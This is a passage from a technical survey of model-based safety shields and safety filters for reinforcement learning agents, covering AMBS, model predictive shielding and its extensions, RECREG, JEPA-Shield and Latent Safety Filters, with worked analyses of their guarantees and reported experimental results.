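1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model produces 512 imagined rollouts that start with this action and then follow the task policy, each 15 steps long. They differ because both the model and the policy involve chance.
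3. For each rollout, the program adds up the predicted costs, counting later ones slightly less. The lower of the two critics' estimates for the last state stands in for the costs after step 15.
4. A rollout counts as clean if the total is below a cutoff. The cutoff corresponds to a single violation at step 30.
5. If at least 99 percent of the rollouts are clean, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action.

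At least 507 of the 512 rollouts must therefore be clean. Each check requires 7,680 predicted steps, compared with 40 for MBHI's check in PuckWorld-L. However, AMBS uses a single world model, so it can't use disagreement between models to detect unreliable forecasts.

The critics extend the look-ahead without accumulating more step-by-step prediction errors, but they make the count of unsafe rollouts less reliable. A critic estimates an average cost, while the count depends on whether each rollout ends in a violation. With the published discount factor of 0.997, the cutoff for counting a rollout as a violation is about 9.2 out of 10. If a rollout is clean for 15 steps and ends in a state with a 90 percent chance of a violation soon afterwards, even a perfectly accurate critic would give that state a cost of at most 9, so the rollout would count as clean. If all 512 rollouts ended like this,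 the agent would carry out an action that leads to a violation nine times out of ten. The critics work better when the future after step 15 is nearly certain.

### What 512 samples can guarantee

The theorems in the AMBS paper assume that each sample has a clear result for all 30 steps. The numbers below come from applying these theorems to the Atari settings.

The program accepts an action when at least 99 percent of the rollouts are clean, which is 9 percentage points above the required 90 percent. This margin, ε = 0.09, must cover all the error in the estimate. If the estimate is off by no more than 9 points, an accepted action has at least a 90 percent chance of causing no violation within 30 steps.

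If the program could sample from the true environment, the only error would come from using a limited number of samples, m = 512. The first theorem limits the probability that this error exceeds the margin to

2e^(−2mε²) = 2e^(−8.29) ≈ 0.0005.

The guarantee would then hold with 99.95 percent confidence at each check.

With a learned model, half of the margin has to cover the model's errors, which leaves 4.5 points for sampling. The second theorem limits the probability of failure to

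2e^(−mε²/2) = 2e^(−2.07) ≈ 0.25,

so the confidence falls to about 75 percent. Only overestimates of safety are dangerous, and the paper's appendix states that 512 samples are enough to keep their probability below 1 percent. If the second theorem's formula counts only overestimates, it gives about 13 percent.

These formulas hold for any probability and are very pessimistic for probabilities close to 100 percent. If rollouts in the model were clean 94.5 percent of the time, the lowest value that still leaves 4.5 points for the model's errors, about 28 out of 512 would be bad on average. The chance of seeing five or fewer bad rollouts would be less than one in ten million, so the number of samples is not the weak point of the guarantee.

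The check is also stricter in practice than its 10 percent limit. Even with a perfect model, the program would reject an action with a 2 percent risk about 94 percent of the time, because 512 rollouts would usually contain more than five violations. The shield therefore interferes with many actions that meet the designer's condition.

### A model error of 0.003 per step

The second theorem also requires the world model's predicted probabilities to be within ε/n = 0.09/30 = 0.003 of the true ones at each step. If the true chance that an enemy appears at the next step is 2 percent, the model's estimate must be between 1.7 and 2.3 percent. This has to hold for every possible event in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and suggest that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough.

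Even a limit of 0.003 per step may be too high. Suppose the model predicts no danger, while the real chance of a violation is 0.3 percent at every step. Over 30 steps, the real risk adds up to 8.6 percent, which is almost the whole 9-point margin, although the theorem reserves half of that margin for sampling. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), states the condition with a different measure of error, which implies a limit of 0.0015 per step.

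Another theorem in the 2023 paper gives the amount of data that would ensure such accuracy when the states can be listed in a table. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, the agent would need to try each action about 14 million times in every square to reach an error of 0.003 with 99 percent confidence. Training on an Atari game took only 10 million steps in total. The theorem's bound is also pessimistic, but even estimating a single fifty-fifty chance to within 0.003 takes more than 180,000 tries.

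For games that the agent sees only as images, the theory provides no such number. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that DreamerV3's training reduces an upper limit on the relevant error. This is a reason to expect the model to improve, but it doesn't show that the error ever falls to 0.003. Early in training the error is almost certainly higher than that, since every part of AMBS starts untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees at this stage and suggest starting from recorded or expert data.

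The guarantee also covers only the task policy. When the program rejects an action, the fallback policy takes over, but the program does not check where that policy will lead. According to the 2024 paper, the agent is then safe only if the fallback policy has converged (finished learning). AMBS may intervene too late for any action to help, whereas a classical shield intervenes while a safe action still exists. Shields that verify the fallback's trajectory address this gap.

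Finally, 30 steps is a short time. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) describes the first shield to guarantee safety without a time limit for continuous systems with unknown dynamics. AMBS gives up that kind of guarantee in order to work directly from images.

### Violations in five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli compared AMBS with plain DreamerV3 and a version with a Lagrangian penalty for violations. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The table shows the number of violations over the whole run.

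| Game | Rule | DreamerV3 | With AMBS | With Lagrangian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KungFuMaster | Lose no energy and no life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 |
| DoubleDunk | Stay in bounds and clear the ball before shooting | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 |
| Seaquest | Avoid hits, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a diver | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 |
| Assault | Avoid hits and overheating | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 |
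| Enduro | Don't crash the car | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 |

AMBS reduced violations in every game, by 97 percent in KungFuMaster and 92 percent in DoubleDunk, but by only 45 percent in Seaquest, 33 percent in Assault and 21 percent in Enduro. The best scores were equal or better, except for a drop of two points in Enduro. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because obeying the rules also helps the player win. An agent that avoids hits in Seaquest survives longer and scores more, so these games don't show how much reward an agent would lose if safety conflicted with it.

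Each result comes from a single training run, because computing power was limited. Chance is unlikely to explain a 39-fold reduction in KungFuMaster, but it could explain much of the difference in Enduro. Two model-free agents without any protection also had fewer violations than AMBS in Enduro and scored slightly higher. IQN had 129,012 violations and Rainbow had 108,000. Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain this, but suggested that DreamerV3 may be less suited to the game.

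AMBS did not bring violations close to zero in any game. The agent still broke the rule about once a minute in KungFuMaster and once every five seconds in Enduro. If a tenth of all 30-step stretches contained one violation each, 10 million steps would contain about 33,000 violations, and Enduro, DoubleDunk and Seaquest all exceeded that number. This is consistent with the theorem, because the totals include early training and the periods when the fallback policy was in control, and one incident can count several times. But it means the theorem's 90 percent is not a limit on how often an agent breaks the rule during training.

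In Seaquest, the classical shield's abstraction helped it prevent every violation of its two rules, which resemble two of the three conditions AMBS had to meet. However, the rules did not cover hits, and predicting hits would require a model of the enemies.

### When the agent and the shield work against each other

The 2024 paper tests AMBS in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot must reach goals without touching hazards. The fastest route often passes through a hazard, so reward and safety conflict. Goodall and Belardinelli write that the original AMBS paper implicitly assumed that the policy with the highest reward was also safe.

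Without that assumption, the original method produced very uneven results. The suspected cause is a conflict between the two policies. The task policy steers the agent towards the hazard, the shield overrides it, and once the danger has passed, the task policy steers back. The shield prevents the accident, but the agent never learns to go around the hazard. The proposed remedy is to subtract a weighted estimate of future costs from the reward when training the task policy.

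The table compares this version with DreamerV3 and a Lagrangian penalty. Each figure is an average over five runs of 1 million frames, or 1.5 million for PointGoal2.

| Task | AMBS return | AMBS violations | Lagrangian return | Lagrangian violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 17.3 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2 | 10.6 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1 | 8.9 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 28,639 |

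AMBS had 43 to 63 percent fewer violations but learned more slowly. These results are stronger evidence than the Atari comparison because they come from several runs and from tasks where the agent gains by taking risks.

In a longer run of 10 million frames on PointGoal1, the version with the simple penalty became unstable and ended with a return of 16.6. Two penalties that were more elaborate gave returns of 18.7 and 19.5, close to the Lagrangian method's 19.7. The penalty that gave 18.7 reduces the influence of rewards from imagined rollouts that contain a violation, so that the agent doesn't learn to repeat high-reward but unsafe behavior.

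Adding a penalty changes what the shield has to do. A classical shield protects any agent, even one that keeps trying to break the rule, but AMBS learns well in Safety Gym only if the task policy itself becomes reasonably safe.

### Learning the shield's probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the classical approach. The method assumes that an engineer can list which states may follow each action but doesn't know how likely each one is. For example, an engineer may know that a robot on a wet floor can slip left or right, but not how often it does.

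The agent counts what happens as it explores. The program uses these counts to estimate a range for each probability, and the ranges narrow as data accumulate. Every 1,000 episodes, it calculates the risk of each action over the next 100 steps, assuming the worst probabilities within the ranges. The shield then blocks actions with a risk above 5 percent. If every action exceeds this limit, the shield allows only those within 1 percentage point of the safest.

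At the start, using the worst case makes an action the agent has never tried look as dangerous as one that has often failed. If the shield blocked both, the agent would never find out that the first was safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in one step out of twenty, when it picks an action at random. When they restricted these random steps to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. The method therefore accepts some accidents during training so that the agent can learn.

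Each experiment ran 100 times, in environments with 202 to 2,000 states. In most of them, the number of violations during training was about the same as with a shield that knew the true probabilities. After training, between 0 and about 8 percent of episodes were unsafe. The highest figure, which exceeds the 5 percent limit, came from a task in which an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. There, the shield rarely found an action that met the limit and mostly had to allow the least dangerous ones. The agent also tended to stay on the first tolerable route it found, because it had more data about that route, which narrowed the ranges and made the route look safer than the alternatives.

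Results in two of the environments depend heavily on the look-ahead horizon. In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes after training.

| Look-ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
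|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In gravity, each extension of the horizon makes the agent safer and reduces its reward. In crossroads, a shield that looks 75 steps ahead does no better than no shield, while one that looks 100 steps ahead prevents every accident. A designer who tested only horizons of 6, 25 and 75 steps would see no improvement and might conclude that looking further ahead was pointless.

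## Proving that a way back exists: model predictive shielding

MBHI and AMBS forecast where the agent's own policy is heading but don't check whether the fallback policy could still rescue the agent. Model predictive shielding (MPS) checks this before every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) developed MPS for robots whose physics the engineer already knows. A program simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the fallback would bring the robot, without an accident, to a region where it can stay safe indefinitely.

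### Accelerating only if the car could still brake

For a car, the fallback can be full braking, and the safe region is a standstill. Suppose again that the car is doing 30 mph, 16 metres from the pedestrian, needs 14 metres to stop, and makes ten decisions a second. If the agent proposes to accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, the car would be 14.6 metres away a tenth of a second later and would need 14.8 metres to stop, so the program rejects the action. If the agent proposes to hold its speed, the car would be 14.7 metres away and would need 14, so the program allows it. If the agent then proposes to hold its speed again, only 13.3 metres would remain, so the program brakes instead. If the car keeps braking, it stops about 70 centimetres short of the pedestrian. But the agent regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes, so the car doesn't have to come to a halt.

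The program checks only whether braking would still work after the agent's next action, not whether the agent's policy will eventually cause a crash. An agent whose policy would drive it straight at the pedestrian can therefore continue while there is still room to stop. The program takes control if the next action would remove the last chance to stop, even if the agent's next ten steps look harmless. Because the check doesn't depend on what the agent would do later, its policy can be untrained, or change at every step, without affecting the result.

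MPS also uses the look-ahead horizon differently from MBHI, which misses accidents if it looks too few steps ahead. In MPS, the fallback must reach the safe region within N steps, so a shorter horizon makes the check stricter. With N set to ten steps, or one second of braking, the car could never go faster than about 14 mph.

### The proof, and what each step needs

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the fallback can reach the safe region from it within N steps while avoiding danger. The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state, and every step from a recoverable state leads to a recoverable state.

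1. The robot starts inside the safe region, so its first state is recoverable.
2. Suppose that the present state is recoverable. If the simulation shows that the agent's action leads to another recoverable state, the robot carries it out, and the next state is recoverable.
3. If the simulation doesn't show this, the fallback acts instead. It has a safe route from the present state, and one step later the robot is simply further along that route. The next state is recoverable again.

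Every state the robot visits is therefore recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe, so the robot stays safe for as long as it runs. At worst, the program rejects every action the agent proposes, and the robot returns to the safe region and stays there.

| Premise | Needed in | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts in the safe region | Step 1 | There is no way back to begin with |
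| The program knows the dynamics and where the obstacles are | Steps 2 and 3 | An action passes although the real robot can't recover |
| The fallback can stay in the safe region forever | Steps 1 and 3 | The accident happens after the simulated route ends |
| Disturbances are absent, or bounded and allowed for | Steps 2 and 3 | A gust or a wet road pushes the robot off its route |
| The check finishes before the next action is due | Step 2 | The program has to act without a result |

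The last premise is the easiest to satisfy. Bastani lets the program treat a check that runs out of time as a rejection, which is safe as long as the fallback's action is quick to compute. The premise about the safe region can be harder to satisfy, because a stopped car is safe only if nothing runs into it, and some robots can't simply stop.

### A pole that falls over if left alone

Bastani tested the method on the cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Even a slight push topples an upright pole, so the safe region needs a controller that actively holds the pole up. Bastani used a standard feedback controller and computed a region around the upright position where the controller provably works. That computation requires polynomial equations of motion, which the cart-pole doesn't have. Bastani used a close polynomial approximation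 instead, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment.

The agent had to move the cart to the right at a set speed while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. It trained on runs of 200 steps. On new runs of that length, it was perfectly safe without the shield, and adding the shield only reduced its reward. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout, but almost none of the states the unshielded agent visited were safe.

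Bastani also tried a shield without the part of the fallback that brings the pole back to the safe region. That version was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved, because the shield rejected any action that would take the pole out of the region.

### Getting around the obstacle instead of stopping

A fallback designed only for safety can hinder the task. As with AMBS in Safety Gym, the agent may keep heading for an obstacle while the fallback keeps stopping it. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) call the resulting loss "recovery regret". For each state where the fallback takes over, recovery regret is the best return possible from that state minus the best return possible once the fallback has taken its action.

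Their method, DMPS, keeps the check and changes the response. After a rejection, a planner searches five steps ahead for the actions with the highest value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵Q(s₅, a₅).

Here r₀ to r₄ are the rewards along the plan, and Q is the agent's learned estimate of the reward after the plan ends. The plain fallback must be able to recover the robot from every state in the plan, so the induction proof still holds. If the planner finds no suitable plan, the plain fallback acts. The agent receives a penalty for the rejected action and also learns from the planner's replacement, which can help it find a way around the obstacle.

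Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the bound on recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of planned steps. If γ is 0.99, five steps shrink the bound by only 5 percent, so the experiments are better evidence of the benefit than the theorem.

They tested DMPS on 13 simulated tasks, with five runs each, and report 76 percent fewer shield interventions than with MPS and a 29 percent higher return. For the eight tasks with moving obstacles, they report averages of 24.7 interventions per episode for DMPS and 124.1 for MPS. But their results for the individual tasks average 21.3 and 90.4, which fits the reported 76 percent reduction better.

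The difference was largest where the goal lay behind two thick, rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. MPS pushed the robot back whenever it tried to enter, and at the end of training most runs still hadn't got past the first wall. For a robot that can accelerate in any direction, MPS intervened 240 times per episode and had a return of −0.9, while DMPS intervened 24 times and had a return of 13.0.

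The planner took 0.4 seconds per decision, but a car making ten decisions a second has only 0.1 seconds for each. The code was unoptimized. The plain fallback could also act while the planner was running, so the delay would reduce reward rather than safety. A more serious limitation is that DMPS, like MPS, needs an environment without randomness and a perfect model of it.

### Five networks and five tubes

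*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends MPS to environments with randomness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object that this extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee. If the model is learned, the simulated way back may not exist in reality, so the proof needs some limit on the simulation's error.

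One way to set this limit is to surround the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the real one, and require the whole tube to stay clear of danger. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, compute a tube from each of five neural networks. Their method, X-MPSC, looks for the action closest to the agent's proposal that begins a safe plan. A plan counts as safe only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the safe region. X-MPSC therefore rejects a plan if even one network's tube fails this test, whereas in MBHI one optimistic model can override three others.

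If the search fails, the robot follows the rest of the last plan that passed, which takes the place of the fallback's route in the proof. The guarantee is that the robot never breaks a limit, provided that:

- a cautious controller can keep it safe where it starts;
- disturbances are bounded;
- the region where plans end really is safe;
- the tubes contain the real path, or at least enclose it between them.

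Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption of an accurate model very strong, since the networks are accurate only where they have data. The safe region is also uncertain, because the program estimates it as the smallest convex shape containing the states from which it has found a plan, and that shape can include states it has never checked.

The networks first trained on 8,000 steps recorded with the cautious controller, which is less than three minutes of data from a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. Unlike the data for SQRL and Recovery RL, the recordings didn't need to contain any accidents. In four simulated tasks (a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone), X-MPSC generally had far fewer violations than the five methods it was compared with, though it still had some. When the researchers added equations of motion to the learned model, with parameters that were off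 by 20 percent, violations fell about tenfold, with none on the pendulum and almost none on the drone.

The search failed in at most 2 percent of steps in most tasks, but in about 39 percent in the worst case on the arm. After N failures in a row, the stored plan runs out and the program replaces the strict limits with penalties, so the proof no longer applies. The search is also slow, so the researchers used at most 20 neurons per layer and applied safety limits to only two variables, such as position and speed.

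### Error ranges from a Gaussian process

Goodall and Belardinelli replace the ensemble with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction. The range is narrow near recorded data and wide far from it. The program calculates how the range grows along the fallback's route. It allows the agent's action only if the range stays within the safe states at every step and ends inside the safe region.

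Each allowed action may carry a small risk, and the guarantee adds these risks up. At one in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90 percent chance of staying safe. Checking such a small risk with sampled futures, as AMBS does, would take about 46,000 samples per decision for 99 percent confidence. (The paper gives this number for a risk of one in 100,000, but the formula it uses would then require about 460,000.)

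The guarantee assumes that the dynamics have no sudden jumps, that the error ranges are reliable, and that the real errors roughly follow a bell curve. An engineer must also supply a simple fallback controller and a region in which it is certain to work. This is a demanding requirement when the dynamics are supposed to be unknown. For one of the test robots, the researchers derived the controller from the simulator.

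The tests covered ten simulated tasks with five runs each. By the end of training, the method had a perfect safety record in all ten. It had violations early in training because the error ranges were not yet reliable. In seven tasks, it had the highest or joint-highest return among the completely safe methods. It did worse in a version of cart-pole where the cart has to move, with a return of 30.7. DMPS reached 65.1 there, but with exact equations and no disturbances. CPO, which has no shield, reached 152.0 with a safety rate of 98 percent.

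On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the shield overrode the agent at every step. There were no violations and the return was 1,000, but that return was just the bonus for staying upright, one point per step. The robot kept its balance without learning to hop. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the fallback controller and the size of the region in which it works, and that finding large enough regions for complex robots is an open problem.

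### Rules that depend on the past

Some rules can't be expressed as a list of forbidden states. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, a rule might require the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Whether it may stay underwater then depends on what happened earlier. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) adds a small automaton that tracks the relevant history. For this rule, the automaton has 31 states, and the check considers the game state and the automaton state together.

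RECREG trains its fallback policy to minimize the probability of ever breaking the rule. An action passes if taking it and then following the fallback carries less risk than the limit for that step, and the limits for all steps add up to the total risk the designer accepts. The method assumes, much as Thomas and colleagues do for SMBPO, that if an action's eventual risk is above the limit, the risk within some fixed number of steps is above it too, so it doesn't need a safe region. The check would fail if that number of steps were too small, as in the crossroads task, where looking 75 steps ahead prevented nothing.

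What RECREG guarantees depends on what the designer knows:

- If all the probabilities are known, the total risk stays within the limit from the first step of training, provided that the fallback is safe enough at the start.
- If the program estimates the probabilities by counting, the guarantee holds with high confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- If the program learns the risk directly, without a model, the guarantee holds once learning has converged, which in theory takes infinitely many tries.

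In the last two cases, the agent also has to try the dangerous actions that a shield is supposed to prevent. As with AMBS, the theory requires an impractical amount of data. In a grid of 16 squares with four moves, it requires trying each move about 40 million times in each square, for a ten-step horizon, an allowed error of 1 percentage point and 99 percent confidence.

Results in the small test environments were better than this suggests. Over ten runs in each, RECREG met its safety target in almost all the environments, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger ones. When the probabilities were known, it earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method with a similar guarantee, in all four environments where the researchers compared them. In one of these four, its measured safety was 95.1 percent against a target of 96 percent, a shortfall within the margin of error.

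For Seaquest, RECREG uses the same kind of world model as AMBS. AMBS follows the task policy through the imagined future, while RECREG follows it for one action and then switches to the fallback. Over five runs for each of two rules, RECREG scored higher than AMBS and kept violations low. The guarantees apply to the game only if the world model is accurate enough, which nobody has shown.

### Parking with a margin measured from past errors

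In *LeWorldModel*, the forecast is a compressed description of future camera images, which doesn't directly give the vehicle's position. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, add one network that converts the forecast into physical motion and another that marks the unsafe areas in the current image. They then measure how far the predicted motion can be from the truth, using a technique called conformal prediction:

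1. Take 1,000 recorded drives that the networks didn't train on, and predict each one.
2. For each drive, note the largest error at any step, relative to the largest error at that step in the training data.
3. Sort the 1,000 results and take the 951st.
4. Use this value to set the width of the tube around every new prediction.

A new drive then stays inside its tube from beginning to end with a probability of at least 95 percent. This holds regardless of how accurate the networks are, because worse predictions produce wider tubes. It does require the new drive to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source.

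The fallback is to stop. The program checks a plan in 0.2-second blocks and keeps the longest opening part after which the vehicle could still stop with the whole tube clear of danger. If the vehicle carries out the resulting plan to the end, it has at least a 95 percent chance of being within the limits at the end of every block. Kim and colleagues also assume that a safe stopping plan exists at the start, that the network misses no unsafe area, and that obstacles don't move.

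In use, however, the vehicle carries out only the first block and then plans again. One parking maneuver in the paper lasted 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and the guarantee applies to each plan separately. The recorded drives also came from experts and other controllers, while the new plans come from an optimizer, which tends to pick plans for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. The new plans may therefore not be exchangeable with the recordings.

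The test consisted of 96 parking tasks in each of three simulated settings. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

| Version | Car | Tractor with trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Without the tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |

The full system had no violations in 288 attempts, so its true violation rate on such tasks is probably below about 1 percent. When it failed, it did not park the vehicle correctly, but it caused no accident. Without the shield, 34.4 percent of the attempts with the trailer were unsafe. With the shield but no tube, some violations occurred in the first two settings. The tube matters because, with a trailer, a small error in the angle between tractor and trailer can put the back of the trailer far from its predicted position, even when the predicted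 path is almost straight. A check of the predicted path alone would miss this.

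## Safety filters for robot arms: Latent Safety Filters and UNISafe

Model predictive shielding needs an engineer to supply a fallback controller and a region where that controller is certain to work. For a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody knows how to write down either. The cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag, and a spill can be unavoidable well before the first sweet falls out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn the fallback and the safe region from camera images.

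Latent Safety Filters adapts reachability analysis, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The classical version needs equations of motion and a written definition of failure. Nakamura and colleagues replace the equations with a world model and the definition with a classifier trained on labelled images.

### One equation for the monitor and the fallback

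Reachability analysis starts with a margin ℓ(s), a number that is negative if state s is a failure and positive otherwise. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the margin can be the gap between them in metres, counted as negative once the car has driven past the point where the pedestrian stands. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the car will ever have, starting from s, if it drives as safely as possible. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

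V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

- f(s, a) is the state that follows if the car takes action a in state s.
- V(f(s, a)) is the smallest margin from that next state onwards.
- The maximum picks the action that keeps this margin largest. V is therefore negative only if every available action leads to failure.
- The minimum compares the result with the present margin and keeps the worse of the two. A run that fails once and then recovers still has a negative value, whereas in an ordinary sum of rewards, later successes could cancel the failure.

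At 30 mph, the car needs 14 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 16 metres away, the gap shrinks to 2 metres under full braking, so V is 2. If the pedestrian is 10 metres away, V is −4, and the negative sign means the car is in an irrecoverable state, even though the present margin is still 10 metres.

The same computation supplies both parts of a safety filter. The sign of V serves as the monitor, and the fallback policy takes the action that attains the maximum. Before the agent acts, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its value. If the value is at or below a small threshold, the fallback acts instead. Model predictive shielding checks whether one particular fallback could still keep the system safe, so a poor fallback makes it overcautious. V assumes the best possible fallback, so an exact solution would let the filter wait until the last safe moment to intervene.

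### Solving the equation inside a world model

Nakamura and colleagues build the filter in three steps:

1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions. It describes each image by a compressed list of numbers, z.
2. They label the recorded images as failures or not and train a classifier on the compressed versions. Its output takes the place of the margin ℓ.
3. They run reinforcement learning inside the world model, starting imagined rollouts from recorded images. This produces one network for V and another for the fallback policy, without any further action by the real robot.

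In one of the experiments, z contains 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution. To make the learning stable, the researchers add a discount factor γ:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted next state. The discount reintroduces a look-ahead horizon. Suppose the margin is 1 in every safe state and −1 in a permanent failure, and that failure is certain in k steps. The value is then 1 − 2γᵏ, which is negative only if γᵏ is above one half. With γ at 0.85, this warning comes four steps before the failure. With γ at 0.9999, it comes about 6,900 steps before, if the networks learn the values accurately.

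### A car with a known answer

The first test used a simulated car simple enough for a program to compute V exactly. The car drives at a constant 1 metre per second, can only steer left, steer right or go straight, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The world model learned from 2,000 drives with random steering. The filter received an overhead image and the car's heading, but not its position.

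The learned monitor had an F1 score of 0.984 on this task. The F1 score combines the share of states the monitor calls safe that really are safe with the share of safe states it recognizes. A filter trained with the car's true position and equations of motion scored 0.987, so working from images lowered the score by only 0.003.

The F1 score weights both kinds of error equally, but calling an unsafe state safe is the dangerous one. By that measure, the image-based monitor was safer than the filter that knew the true position, despite having a lower F1 score. About 22 percent of the states were unsafe, and the published breakdown implies that the monitor missed 1.4 percent of these, compared with 5 percent for the filter.

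The fallback was slightly less reliable than the monitor. Nakamura and colleagues started the car in 250 states from which the exact solution always avoids the obstacle. The learned fallback avoided it from 240 of those states, and the fallback given the true position avoided it from 246.

### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would not have worked. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the fallen blocks only at step 28.

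The arm's task policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks but still toppled them in 36 percent of runs. The table compares the new filter with SQRL, the safety-critic method described earlier, over 50 starting positions. Both used the same world model and failure classifier, so they differed mainly in what their critics learned to estimate.

| Filter | Success | Block toppled | Not finished |
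|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter SQRL filter had 11 failures and the Latent Safety Filter had 10, so they were about equally safe. The Latent Safety Filter finished the task more often, but one run in five still ended with a toppled block.

The third test used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled some Skittles in the other 150. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the spills by hand.

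They then trained a deliberately poor task policy to imitate people lifting the bag by its closed end. In those demonstrations, the bag was sealed inside so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a 63.6 percent reduction. In three of the four spills with the filter, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. The 63.6 percent reduction therefore applies to a policy designed to fail, and it comes from only 30 runs.

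### A filter that overrules a person

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether the same filter could override a person, the reverse of HIRL, where a person overrides the machine. The person steered the arm through a virtual-reality headset while the filter checked each movement 15 times a second. When the person pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter took over and kept the sweets inside. It slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere when the person held the bag by its open end.

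A filter's false alarms are more serious when it can override the human. In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model on drives with no right turns. The filter then classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. With a human driver, such a filter could block the right turn that would prevent the accident.

The filter also depends on objects behaving as they did in the recordings. When the researchers replayed a movement known to cause a spill, the filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the system recognized the new bags as similar to the recorded ones but mispredicted how they would move. They state that the method has no formal guarantee of safety, because the world model, the classifier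 and the value function can all be wrong.

### An escape that exists only in the model

A world model can also predict an impossible return to safety. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with the simulated car and a second forbidden area, which the car never entered in the training data. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the car in the predicted images jumped out of it and reappeared in a safe place. The model had no examples of a car in that area, so it predicted something similar to the examples it did have.

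Such a jump raises V in every state that leads to it. Because the equation takes the maximum over actions, one action with an imaginary escape can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. This problem, called model exploitation, disables both parts of the filter. The monitor lets the car continue, and the fallback policy may choose the imaginary escape because it picks the action with the highest value.

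Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't solve the problem, because the state after the jump looks ordinary and only the step that led to it is unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues tested this with data that contained no failures. A check on predicted states alone classified 44 percent of the unsafe states as safe. The same kind of check on states and actions together reduced this to 12 percent, and the measure used in their filter, UNISafe, reduced it to 5 percent.

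### Separating ignorance from noise

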